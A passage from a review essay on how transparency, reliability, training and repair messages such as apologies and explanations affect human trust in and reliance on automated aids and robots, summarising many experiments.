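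The most informative recent experiment varied both the transparency of a decision aid and how often it was right. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Thunderstorms and other conditions along the route could raise or lower any of these, and the importance of each factor changed from mission to mission.

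The aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. Participants had 60 seconds to choose, and also had to say whether the information behind the recommendation was accurate. Everyone saw a bar chart of the aid's final scores and a table showing which vehicle did better on each factor. About half also saw how the aid had calculated the scores, including which conditions it had considered and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the aid had overlooked a thunderstorm, the storm's symbol was missing from the chart, so participants could spot the omission by looking at the map. The aid was right 65 percent of the time for some participants and 90 percent for others.

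When the aid's advice was good and Plan A was the right choice, participants with the fuller display both chose it and correctly judged the information behind it 94 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those with the simpler display. People did significantly worse with a less reliable aid only when they had the simpler display. Those who saw the calculations also reached correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0, and rated their workload slightly lower.

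Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency eliminated the extra under-reliance that comes with an unreliable aid. But they also counted a response as wrong when someone accepted the right plan and missed a mistake in the information behind it, even though that person had not rejected any good advice. Part of the improvement may therefore be in spotting mistakes, which the fuller display made much easier. Spotting mistakes is useful because it shows that people understood the advice they were accepting, but it is not quite the same as being willing to rely on a system that often errs.

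The fuller display made no significant difference to trust. On a five-point scale, participants' trust averaged 3.14 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one. With the fuller display, people made better use of the aid without trusting it more, which is preferable to a rise in trust with no improvement in use.

The fuller display was much less help when the recommended plan was wrong. Participants with the more reliable aid rejected 65 percent of bad plans with the fuller display, even though it showed the evidence against them, and 67 percent with the simpler one. Participants with the less reliable aid rejected 76 percent with the fuller display.

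Gegoff and colleagues think people who found the aid usually right probably stopped examining its reasons closely. They couldn't tell from their data whether participants ignored the extra information or looked at it without understanding it. There was a similar problem with the students in the spacecraft simulation who opened the right readings but still didn't notice that the diagnosis was wrong. Transparency lets people check for errors, but they are less likely to check when the system is more reliable.

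The experiment was also a fairly easy test of the claim about unforeseen failures, because participants were using the display to look for the kinds of errors they had been taught to expect. Before they started, they watched a 20-minute video about the aid. They knew that it could miss a condition or miscalculate its effect, and after every mission they learned whether it had been right.

Gegoff and colleagues found only two earlier experiments that had varied both reliability and transparency. In one, people worked with a simulated swarm of vehicles whose automation was right 70 or 90 percent of the time. Transparency improved their use of the automation and their trust in it, but the benefit did not depend on reliability. In the other, participants monitored a team of soldiers and a robotic squad member that was right 67 or 100 percent of the time. Higher reliability raised their trust,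 and transparency had no detectable effect. So only one experiment so far has found that transparency helps most with an unreliable aid.

### What reviews of the research have found

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, summarise two reviews, by Bhaskara and colleagues and by van de Merwe and colleagues, and a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues. People and automation together usually performed better when people could see the reasons for the automation's outputs, especially if they were deciding whether to accept a suggestion. Showing only an outline of the system's plan did not generally help. Patton and colleagues describe better calibrated trust as the clearest benefit. But they list several studies that found no improvement in performance and one in which transparency made it worse.

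Gegoff and colleagues give a similar account of accuracy. They also report that in most studies transparency sped up decisions or didn't affect their speed, and reduced workload or left it unchanged, though there were exceptions on both points. Findings on trust itself were inconsistent, and in one study people used the automation less accurately because they became too ready to agree with it.

A display that works should raise operators' trust in a reliable system and lower it in an unreliable one, so studies of different systems should find different effects on trust even if transparency improves calibration in all of them. The average effect on trust across many studies is therefore a poor measure of whether transparency works.

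The evidence was thin until recently. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found only five studies that had compared different levels of transparency. Researchers connected with the three-level model also carried out several of the experiments that support it. Gegoff's team in Australia and Kox's in the Netherlands have since added independent evidence. However, the evidence still comes largely from students and other novices working on simulations.

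### The cost in attention

The main objection to transparency is that operators have to read and interpret the information the system gives them. Kox and colleagues concede that people working alongside a robot often lack the time, skill or attention to do this during an operation. An operator who had to follow everything the robot did would save no effort by delegating to it.

In the armour experiment, studying the display can easily take more time than it saves. Light armour saves at most 4 seconds per building, so a participant who studies the display for longer than that before choosing light armour would have been faster putting on heavy armour without looking.

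The 2018 review describes a clear case in which one extra detail did harm. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while doing several other tasks, and an assistant called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. The simplest version gave no reason for the change. A second version gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third also gave the age of the information, such as one hour for the fog report.

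When participants knew little about the alternative route, giving them a reason made them less likely to accept bad recommendations uncritically, and they chose better routes. Participants who were also told the age of the report performed about as badly as those given no reason. The review suggests that the extra detail was hard to interpret. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and a busy operator can't easily tell which.

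Participants in that experiment reported less trust when they had the reasons alone than when they had no reasons, or reasons with the age of the report. Yet they made the best decisions with the reasons alone, so a designer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have chosen the wrong display.

In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons helped little overall. People who described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when they received reasons, although the two groups were equally complacent without them. Reasons may be less useful to people who can already see the facts, and may give some of them an excuse to stop checking.

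A clear reason can also make no difference. Patton and colleagues recruited 128 people online for a task modelled on a naval radar screen. Participants moved their own ship and watched how six others responded, to work out which one was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing them. In earlier experiments, unaided people had been right only about half the time. In this one, an imperfect but accurate aid highlighted the most suspicious ship, and half of the participants also read the aid's reason for choosing it.

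The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the statement added little. Patton and colleagues had noted beforehand that written explanations may compete for the same mental resources as the task. Keeping track of six moving ships already takes a lot of memory, and a person who can't keep track of them can't check a claim about how one of them has been moving. If this is right, explanations will tend to be least useful in the hardest tasks, where people most need help.

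Better design can reduce the burden on operators. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which a vehicle's icon is larger if it can arrive sooner and fainter if it is poorly equipped for the job. An operator can see at a glance why the planner did not choose the nearest vehicle. Gegoff and colleagues think their use of icons and charts explains why their fuller display made people faster when text-based displays in other experiments had not. Adding graphics does not always help, though. In an air traffic study that Chen and colleagues cite, showing uncertainty with colours and symbols helped people judge the traffic, but adding the aircraft's projected paths did not significantly increase their accuracy.

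Akash and colleagues propose a system that adjusts how much information it shows to suit the operator's trust and workload. It estimates trust from whether the operator follows its advice, and workload from how long the operator takes to respond. They tested three versions against an aid that did not adapt, and concluded that adjusting transparency can improve how well people and automation perform together. But following advice is an ambiguous sign of trust, because an operator who checks ten correct recommendations and accepts them all leaves the same record as one who has stopped checking.

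## The case that performance matters more than either remedy

Neither training nor transparency makes a system err less often, so those who put performance first would rather improve the system itself. If engineers raised the obstacle-spotting camera's accuracy in fog from 60 to 90 percent, it would be right about 94 percent of the time overall. That is slightly better than the 91 percent an operator could reach by learning to work by eye in fog, or the 93 percent with a display that exposed half of the camera's errors. The operator would also have nothing extra to remember or check.

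The argument extends to trust, on the view that people trust a machine because they think it is good at its job. There is better evidence that people come to trust a good system without much help than that training and explanations can't get them to trust a bad one.

### Competence as the basis of trust

The classic evidence comes from two experiments that Muir and Moray published in 1996. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could set its pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Participants used the automation when they trusted it and ran the pump by hand when they distrusted it.

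When people distrusted one function of a component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. This loss of trust is much narrower than the wholesale abandonment that advocates of training want to prevent.

The original study had only six participants, all male engineering students, according to *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020). Lee repeated the study twice for this University of Tsukuba thesis. The first repetition used twelve male students, and Lee analysed data from nine. Lee built errors into both the pump and its display. In some sessions, for example, the pump ran 10 percent faster than instructed, and in others the displayed flow rate varied randomly around the true one.

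Trust averaged 83.0 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 74.9 when it was randomly wrong. Faults in the pump had no significant overall effect on trust, although production scores were lowest when the pump consistently ran too fast. Lee's second repetition, with six women and six men who studied engineering, again found that only display errors significantly affected overall trust. In these experiments, trust followed visible signs of good performance more closely than actual performance. Better performance may therefore not be enough to repair trust, because operators may not notice it.

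Lee also disputes that competence is the best predictor of trust, but the disagreement is mostly about terminology. In the first repetition, ratings of the pump's "responsibility" explained 76 percent of the variation in trust, compared with 62 percent for competence. The competence question was whether the pump performed its function properly, and the responsibility question was whether it performed the task it was designed to do. Many people would give the same answer to both.

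### What explanations add to good and bad systems

The last experiment in the programme on the robotic mule tested whether more transparency could make up for the robot's errors. In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) had participants monitor a simulated squad of soldiers and its robot while looking for targets. The soldiers always responded correctly to events along the route, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted the situation and did the wrong thing.

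In the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), reliability affected people's trust in a robot more than transparency did. People who had seen the robot make an error kept rating it as less reliable even when it made no more mistakes. Their ratings improved slowly, but their confidence in their own assessments stayed low for the rest of the trials. Extra transparency raised trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Neither transparency nor reliability affected people's workload, their awareness of the situation or how well they spotted targets.

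This is weaker evidence against transparency than it first appears. Even the less transparent robot always explained its actions, the reasons for them and the outcome it expected. The more transparent one added the logic behind its decisions. Because both robots explained themselves, the results from Wright and colleagues can't show how people would have reacted to the same errors with no explanation.

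Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, did make that comparison. They analysed data from 140 online workers, who each carried out three simulated missions to search eight buildings. A robot scanned each building first and said whether it was safe. Putting on protective gear took time, but anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died, and the mission started again.

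One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally called a dangerous building safe. Some participants received only the robot's assessment. Others also learned its confidence as a percentage or what each sensor had detected.

| Robot and explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
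| Faulty, none | 4.3 | 72% | 52% |
| Faulty, confidence | 6.2 | 92% | 97% |
| Faulty, sensor readings | 6.1 | 87% | 94% |
| Always right, none | 6.4 | 93% | 77% |
| Always right, confidence | 6.2 | 88% | 95% |
| Always right, sensor readings | 6.6 | 93% | 92% |

When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference to any of these measures. Those who put performance first would expect this result, but the experiment may have been too small to be conclusive. Each group had only 21 to 30 people, and the rise in successful missions from 77 percent to more than 90 percent would be important if it were real.

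The results for the faulty robot are a serious problem for the performance view. People who received either kind of explanation trusted it almost as much as the perfect robot, and they made far better decisions than people who received none. The robot was wrong about 17 percent of the time, so a person who obeyed every recommendation would have been right about 83 percent of the time. People who received no explanation were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for those who knew the robot's confidence.

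Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. Its other sensors still worked, so its confidence fell when their readings conflicted with the camera's, and people could learn to put on the gear whenever its confidence was low. Someone who puts performance first could accept this account, since the person and the robot performed well together, but would have to give up the claim that explanations can't win trust for a system that keeps making mistakes.

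They could still object that this fault was easy for the robot to detect. If the camera had been its only sensor, there would have been no conflicting readings to lower its confidence. Participants also had the explanations from the first building onwards, so the experiment shows that explanations can preserve trust in a faulty robot but doesn't test whether they can restore it.

### How fast trust recovers through performance alone

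If good performance can rebuild trust on its own, operators of a system that engineers have fixed may need neither training nor greater transparency. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, about three good recommendations made up for one bad one. At that rate, trust in a system that is right three times out of four would stay roughly level. A system that is right 95 percent of the time has 19 successes for every failure, so trust in it should recover quickly. Reliability therefore matters a great deal to recovery, although people don't adjust their trust as regularly as this calculation assumes.

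In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues tested trust recovery with a simulated medical X-ray task. Participants received support that was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. Their trust fell after the failures and recovered once the support improved, and their behaviour followed the same pattern. They forgave an AI system as readily as they forgave a human.

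Other studies differ on whether trust recovers fully. According to Lee, trust did not return to its earlier level in the 1992 pasteurisation experiment, but it did in several later experiments on automated driving. In one of these, by Kraus and colleagues (2019), the car occasionally issued a request for the driver to take over because it could not handle the situation. Trust dipped just after each request and then went on rising. Drivers probably forgive a failure more easily when the car alerts them to it than when it happens without warning, which may explain some of the difference.

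Good performance can also fail to restore trust at all. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had 98 people complete 300 trials judging whether a briefly displayed image contained more blue or more orange. In each trial, an aid recommended an answer before the participant decided. The aid's reliability fell from 100 to 50 percent for 45 people, in steps of ten points every 50 trials, and rose from 50 to 100 percent for the other 53.

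Trust declined in both groups. It lagged behind at first as one group's aid got worse. The other group's aid improved, but their trust kept falling even after the aid became perfect. This group's decline was large by the usual statistical standards (a partial eta squared of 0.385). In a second experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70 percent of the time and soon became perfect. Their trust rose over the first 200 trials and then levelled off.

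An aid that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss, and people who start with such an aid may dismiss it. Rittenberg and colleagues therefore advise giving people automation only once it is reliable enough. Wang and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment with a different task, in which early drops in a robot's reliability damaged trust much more than later ones.

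The participants also had little way of knowing that the aid had improved. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation*, an account from the laboratory that ran the study, points out that they received no direct feedback on the aid's performance. If they had stopped checking its advice against their own judgement, they would have missed the change. The participants in the picture-recognition experiment, whose trust did follow the aid's reliability, learned the right answer after every trial.

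Yet people's accuracy rose as the aid improved, which suggests that they were still using its advice, at least when they were unsure, even as they said they trusted it less and less. Trust also followed reliability more closely when people were more confident in their own ability at the task, perhaps because they felt better able to judge the aid.

So an improvement may have to be visible before it can repair trust. Where operators get no feedback, someone has to tell them that the system has improved, or the system has to show evidence of it. Repairing trust then still requires at least a modest form of training or transparency.

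### Where good performance is not enough

Advocates of both remedies can reply that no real system is always right, so designers can learn little about real machines from the perfect robot in the building-search experiment. A good average can also hide a dangerous weakness. Konaev and colleagues give the example of the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The driving system had recognised pedestrians very accurately in simulations, but it dealt poorly with people who behaved unexpectedly, such as by jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. Engineers may eventually fix such a weakness, but operators have to work with the system as it is until then.

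Recovery through experience also requires operators to keep using the system. Three participants in Lee's first repetition ran the plant entirely by hand during the test, so an improvement in the automatic controller would not have affected their trust.

Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Distrustful operators are therefore well placed to notice an improvement if they leave the automation running, but a good record makes people less watchful. In the experiment on choosing unmanned vehicles, for example, people with the fuller display rejected a smaller share of bad plans when the aid was more reliable.

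People were less careful with the better aid, which is a real drawback of reliability, but they still acted on fewer than half as many bad recommendations. The better aid gave bad advice 10 times in 100, and people accepted about 3 or 4 of those recommendations. The worse aid gave bad advice 35 times in 100, and people accepted about 8. The argument from over-reliance is therefore strongest where a single missed error could be disastrous, or where operators who rarely need to step in forget how.

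*Trusted Partners* gives a broader reason not to depend on engineering alone. Konaev and colleagues write that military research has concentrated on building trust into systems through features such as reliability, robustness and transparency. They call these advances "necessary, but not sufficient" for trust to develop and become well calibrated, and want more research on people's attitudes to technology and the changing conditions in which they use it. Their argument applies equally to relying only on better performance and relying only on better displays.

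If safety protocols rather than operators decide when a faulty system returns to use, operators who have to work with the repaired system will get the chance to see it succeed. This can solve part of the problem of lost experience. But operators who are required to keep a system on can still ignore its recommendations.

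## Whether either remedy restores trust after a failure

Most of the evidence for both remedies concerns protecting trust before a failure rather than repairing it afterwards. The pilots who saw the de-icing system's changing confidence had that information throughout their flights. The students in the spacecraft simulation practised with a faulty aid before the test.

Protecting trust during a failure is easy to confuse with repairing it afterward. Suppose an operator's trust in a system is 80 out of 100, and a warning limits the loss from a failure to 10 points, leaving trust at 70. Without the warning, trust falls to 50 and a good explanation raises it to 65. The operator who had the warning ends up with more trust, although none was repaired. An experimenter who measured trust only at the end couldn't tell protection from repair. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust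 repair strategies* notes that most studies of repair measure trust only after the repair and compare one strategy with another.

De Visser and colleagues distinguish between dampening, which lowers trust that is too high, and repair, which raises trust that is too low. The drone teams' calibration training dampened trust by lowering expectations before the pilot failed. The same training could do harm after a failure. An operator who has switched off the obstacle-spotting camera after a bad night in fog already knows that it makes mistakes, and needs to learn that it is right 95 percent of the time in clear weather.

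*Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a doctoral dissertation by Kox (2025), also separates preventive strategies from reactive ones, and informational strategies from those that appeal to emotion. A system that gives its level of uncertainty along with its advice uses a preventive, informational strategy, while one that expresses regret after an error uses a reactive, emotional one. Transparency can be preventive or reactive, depending on when the operator gets the information. Kox adds that losing some trust can be a sensible response to poor performance. Repair is therefore only worth attempting when people trust a system less than its performance warrants.

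### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Most research on trust repair concerns what a robot should say after a mistake. The usual options are to apologise, deny responsibility, explain what happened or promise to do better. Of these, only an explanation is a form of transparency. Early results conflicted. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not.

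Esterwood and Robert later conducted a meta-analysis of 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared each strategy with no repair attempt. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and concluded that researchers need to change their approach.

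Statisticians often call a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation small. If apologies had an effect of that size, the average person who received one would trust the robot more than about 58 percent of people who received nothing, compared with 50 percent if apologies had no effect.

The comparison with no repair is important because, without it, an apology can get the credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

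The result casts doubt on whether a system's messages can restore trust after a failure, but it is weaker evidence against transparency in general. In experiments of this kind, an explanation is often only a sentence or two about a past error. It doesn't help the operator judge the next output, as a display of the system's reasons or confidence might. The average effect can also look weak when a strategy works well in some situations and fails in others.

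Repeated mistakes make repair harder. In *Three Strikes and You are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert studied 240 people working with a robot that violated their trust three times and tried to repair it after each violation. According to the World Economic Forum (2023), none of the four repair strategies fully restored trust. *When Robots Say No* suggests this may be because the next violation came before trust had time to recover.

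Full recovery may not have been desirable, since the robot had just failed three times. Esterwood advised confirming that a robot has mastered a task before it tries to regain trust, because otherwise the loss may be permanent. People who put performance first would largely agree.

A promise to improve helps restore trust only if the system then performs better. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment in which such a promise raised trust more than an explanation did. It also cites one in which a robot made a promise and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its failure at all.

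Denying responsibility for a failure has a poor record. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes a system for detecting and repairing robots' failures, summarises earlier work in which denial was sometimes worse than making no attempt to repair trust. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than either an apology or compensation, whether the robot had shown incompetence or a lack of integrity.

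Robots may regain more trust by making up for their mistakes than by talking about them. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly violated people's trust and followed each violation with a repair message. Offering compensation was the most effective strategy, and it also made people more willing to work with the robot again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe another study in which robots regained more trust by correcting their own mistakes than by waiting for permission to correct them or not reacting.

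### When the explanation comes after the error

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, tested whether explanations and expressions of regret restore trust. Participants carried out a task resembling a first-person shooter game with a robot that failed to detect an approaching enemy. The robot then explained what had happened, expressed regret, did both or did neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the robot expressed regret, and it recovered most when the robot also gave an explanation.

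A later experiment shows that the reason itself can make matters better or worse. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two virtual scouting missions, led by a guide that could detect explosives. The guide was a soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. On each mission, the guide steered the student safely past one explosive, but another later went off a few metres ahead.

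On one mission, the guide then admitted giving bad advice and said, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. Students rated the guide's ability, integrity and benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) on five-point scales.

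| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the guide admitted an error, its benevolence and integrity ratings returned almost to their starting points. When it said it had put speed first, its integrity rating barely moved and its benevolence rating fell further. Students reacted the same way to the soldier and the robot.

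Every student heard an explanation on both missions, so the experiment can't show how far trust would have recovered without one. The rise in ability ratings is especially hard to interpret because it was about the same after both explanations, and some of it may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. The difference in benevolence ratings is more convincing because the same amount of time had passed on both missions.

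The recovery in perceived ability is also a little worrying. Students rated the guide as more competent after it explained that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. Nothing in the explanation suggested that anyone had fixed the sensor, so the guide may well miss the next explosive. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Kox and colleagues suggest that admitting the failure may have worked as an apology or made the guide seem aware of its situation. Either effect would raise trust without making the guide more accurate.

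The explanation that reduced trust more may also have been more useful. Students learned from it that the guide would risk their safety to save time, which was important for predicting how it would behave in future. If they trusted the guide less as a result, their trust became better calibrated, even though the explanation failed to repair it.

### Explaining a refusal

A robot can also lose trust by doing the right thing. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a computer game in which they fought fires in a building with a robot teammate, whose help they needed for some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds because it was helping someone else get out. Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help with an evacuation first. None of them could see the person it was helping.

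Trust initially fell about as much with the explanation as without it. On a ten-point scale, average trust dropped from 8.0 to 4.7 among players who received the explanation and from 8.1 to 4.3 among those who did not. As the game went on, players who received the explanation regained nearly all of the trust they had lost, reaching 7.9. Those who did not receive it regained about half, reaching 6.2, by continuing to work with a robot that helped them.

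This is some of the clearest evidence that an explanation can speed up recovery, but it has two weaknesses. "I'm busy" is a curt reply, and some of the difference may come from its rudeness rather than a lack of information. The difference was also much smaller on a longer trust questionnaire that players completed before and after the game. Scores fell by 5.8 points with the explanation and 6.4 without it. The researchers took this as further support for explanations because only the larger fall was statistically significant, but two such similar falls are not evidence that the explanation made a difference.

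Both this robot and the guide that put speed first had made a deliberate choice, but explaining the choice helped trust in this robot and hurt trust in the guide. This is probably because most people would accept that rescuing someone comes before helping a teammate put out a fire, but may not accept being led into danger to save time. An explanation can therefore repair trust when the operator would agree with the reason, but otherwise a truthful explanation may do more harm than silence.

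### Whether the details matter

Tabatabaei and colleagues tested whether a precise explanation repairs trust better than a vague one, as advocates of transparency would expect. In their study, 54 people took turns with a real robot to place the pieces of six puzzles. The robot failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or closing its gripper too loosely to pick a piece up.

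Each participant saw the robot react to its failures in three ways. In one, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. In the third, it said exactly what had gone wrong, apologised, and corrected the mistake if it had misplaced or dropped a piece.

Trust averaged 6.7 on a seven-point scale after the first puzzle, when nothing had gone wrong, and 5.7 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem than if it simply carried on. But the exact explanation did not raise trust significantly more than the vague one, even though the robot also corrected its own mistake. When the robot had only frozen, its reaction did not significantly affect trust, perhaps because it had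 already started moving again.

This suggests that people mostly want to know that the robot has noticed the problem. That is useful to know, since operators have to find any errors the robot misses. But the finding gives little support to the idea that trust recovers because people understand the cause of the failure. However, Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which detailed explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements. The researchers had also told participants that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes, so people may have been unusually disappointed when it seemed not to notice.

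### Why the results are mixed

*A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies*, by Richard Pak and Ericka Rovira, argues that repairing trust is a form of persuasion. It uses the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology that a message can change someone's attitude in two ways.

On the central route, a person thinks carefully about the message. The message must contain information, such as the cause of an error, and the person must have the ability, motivation and time to consider it. On the peripheral route, the person responds to simple cues without much thought, as when a passenger accepts a car's apology at face value. The route depends on the person as well as the message. If a self-driving car swerves and only apologises, a passenger who spots the pothole it was avoiding can still work out the explanation.

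Under the theory, trust that returns by the central route should last longer and grow stronger when the message is repeated. Trust that returns by the peripheral route should fade quickly, and repeated apologies should lose their effect. A heavy workload should make explanations less effective but have little effect on apologies, because an apology takes hardly any thought to process.

This could explain why regret mattered so much in the shooter-like task of 2021, if players were too busy to think about the robot's reasons. It also fits an online experiment that Pak and Rovira discuss, in which people decided whether to follow a robot out of a building in an emergency after it had already failed them once. An apology or a promise right after the mistake had no effect, but either one worked if it came later, close to when the researchers measured trust. Pak and Rovira think the early messages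 may have worked at first and then worn off. Alternatively, people may find a message more useful when they are about to make a decision.

The theory also allows for individual differences, which researchers have rarely measured. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, people with a stronger general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies. In the firefighting game, players with negative attitudes to robots reported lower trust at the end, although these attitudes were unrelated to trust at the start. Repair may therefore work least well on the people most inclined to give up on a system.

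The theory's main weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can attribute an apology's success to the peripheral route and its failure to an effect that faded before anyone measured it. For example, in an experiment that tested ten strategies with videos of a self-driving car, a simple apology helped but an explanation did not. Pak and Rovira classify the explanation as high in information, but then suggest that it failed because it may not have contained enough detail. They call their readings of past studies "highly speculative" and offer them as illustrations.

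If people think about explanations, repetition should make them more effective, but *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that explanations become less effective as violations accumulate, just as apologies and promises do. Defenders of the theory that people think about explanations could reply that people had stopped listening, or that the explanations contained too little information. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to set different levels of workload and information in advance, and measure trust both immediately and after a delay.

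If the theory is even roughly right, however, the small average effect in the meta-analysis is less discouraging, because it would combine the effects of good explanations that people had time to consider with those of poor ones they barely took in. Pak and Rovira themselves thought in 2023 that a formal meta-analysis might be premature, partly because the strategies studied varied so widely.

### Retraining operators who have lost trust

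The evidence on training has a more basic gap. Masalonis, Woroch and colleagues, Bahner and colleagues, and Johnson and colleagues did not test whether situation-specific training, which teaches operators where a system is reliable, leads operators who have already lost trust in the system to use it again. Part of the reason may be that researchers such as Pak and Rovira define repair as something the system does.

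Their theory nevertheless offers an argument for retraining. A classroom suits the central route because operators have time to think, the instructor can go into detail and nobody is relying on the machine in the meantime. An explanation on a screen during an emergency has none of these advantages. If careful thought does produce lasting changes in trust, a course after a failure could work better than any explanation the system displays at the time. That is a prediction, though, and it depends on operators wanting to learn. Some will be eager to find out what went wrong, while others may see the course as an attempt to sell them a machine they have already rejected.

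There is some indirect evidence that people can learn to trust an imperfect system by learning how it tends to behave. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study in which professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they got better at anticipating what it would do. In another study, logistics professionals grew to trust an imperfect AI planning system because they learned to expect its suggestions and make small adjustments. However, these people kept working with the system, unlike an operator who has switched one off.

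The puzzle experiment tested more directly whether predictable failures do less damage. Eighteen participants saw the same kind of failure three times, while the other 36 saw three different kinds. If knowing what to expect protects trust, the first group should have trusted the robot more by the end, but the difference was not significant. The first group rated the robot as more intelligent after the second failure, but this difference had disappeared by the third.

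With so few people in one of the groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The participants also had to discover the pattern themselves, and they could use it to predict only how the robot would fail, not when, while a course could teach both. To find out whether such a course would bring operators back, researchers would need to have a system fail while people are using it voluntarily, retrain half of those who give up on it, and compare how many in each half switch it back on in the situations where it works.

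## Whether operators rely on the system more wisely or only trust it more

A remedy can restore operators' trust in a system without making them better at judging its outputs. For example, an operator who has lost faith in the obstacle-spotting camera might accept 70 percent of its outputs without being able to tell which are right. Of every 100 outputs, 86 are right and 14 are wrong, so the operator accepts about 60 right ones and 10 wrong ones. One remedy might raise acceptance to 90 percent of all outputs, or about 77 right ones and 13 wrong ones. Another might raise acceptance of right outputs to 90 percent but lower acceptance of wrong ones to 30 percent, or about 77 right ones and 4 wrong ones. A trust questionnaire might show the same improvement after either remedy.

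A remedy that only raises trust can still improve decisions overall. The camera is right 86 percent of the time and the operator working by eye 80 percent, so the extra reliance adds about one correct decision in 100. In fog, though, the camera is right only 60 percent of the time, and the same extra reliance makes decisions worse. Operators rely on a system more wisely only if they accept more of its correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones.

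### Measuring reliance separately from trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do with each recommendation. Two common measures of reliance are how often people's final decisions agree with the system and how often they change their minds after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, that neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

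Rates of over-reliance and under-reliance take account of whether the system was right. Thirteen of the 22 experiments measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. An experiment that measures only over-reliance can't distinguish people who have become more discerning from people who have become suspicious of everything.

Even these rates can be misleading, because a person may agree with good advice after reaching the same answer alone. Newer experiments ask for an answer before showing the advice, then look at the cases where the two disagree. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and "relative self-reliance" is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. A good remedy should raise one without lowering the other. A merely persuasive display will make people switch more often in both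 situations.

Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for an initial answer, which makes them a little artificial. A pilot who hears an alarm has seldom reached an independent diagnosis first, and having to commit to an answer may make people think harder. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing" (design features that make people stop and think) among the interventions that improved reliance. The interventions they list as having no effect include explanations based on examples or on the most influential inputs, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Nearly all of the participants were novices.

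### Aviators whose trust did not predict what they did

Professionals' trust in automation can also fail to match their behaviour. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, describes a test of 17 Army aviators on a simulator that gave them four tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, and the simulator prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90 percent in the other two.

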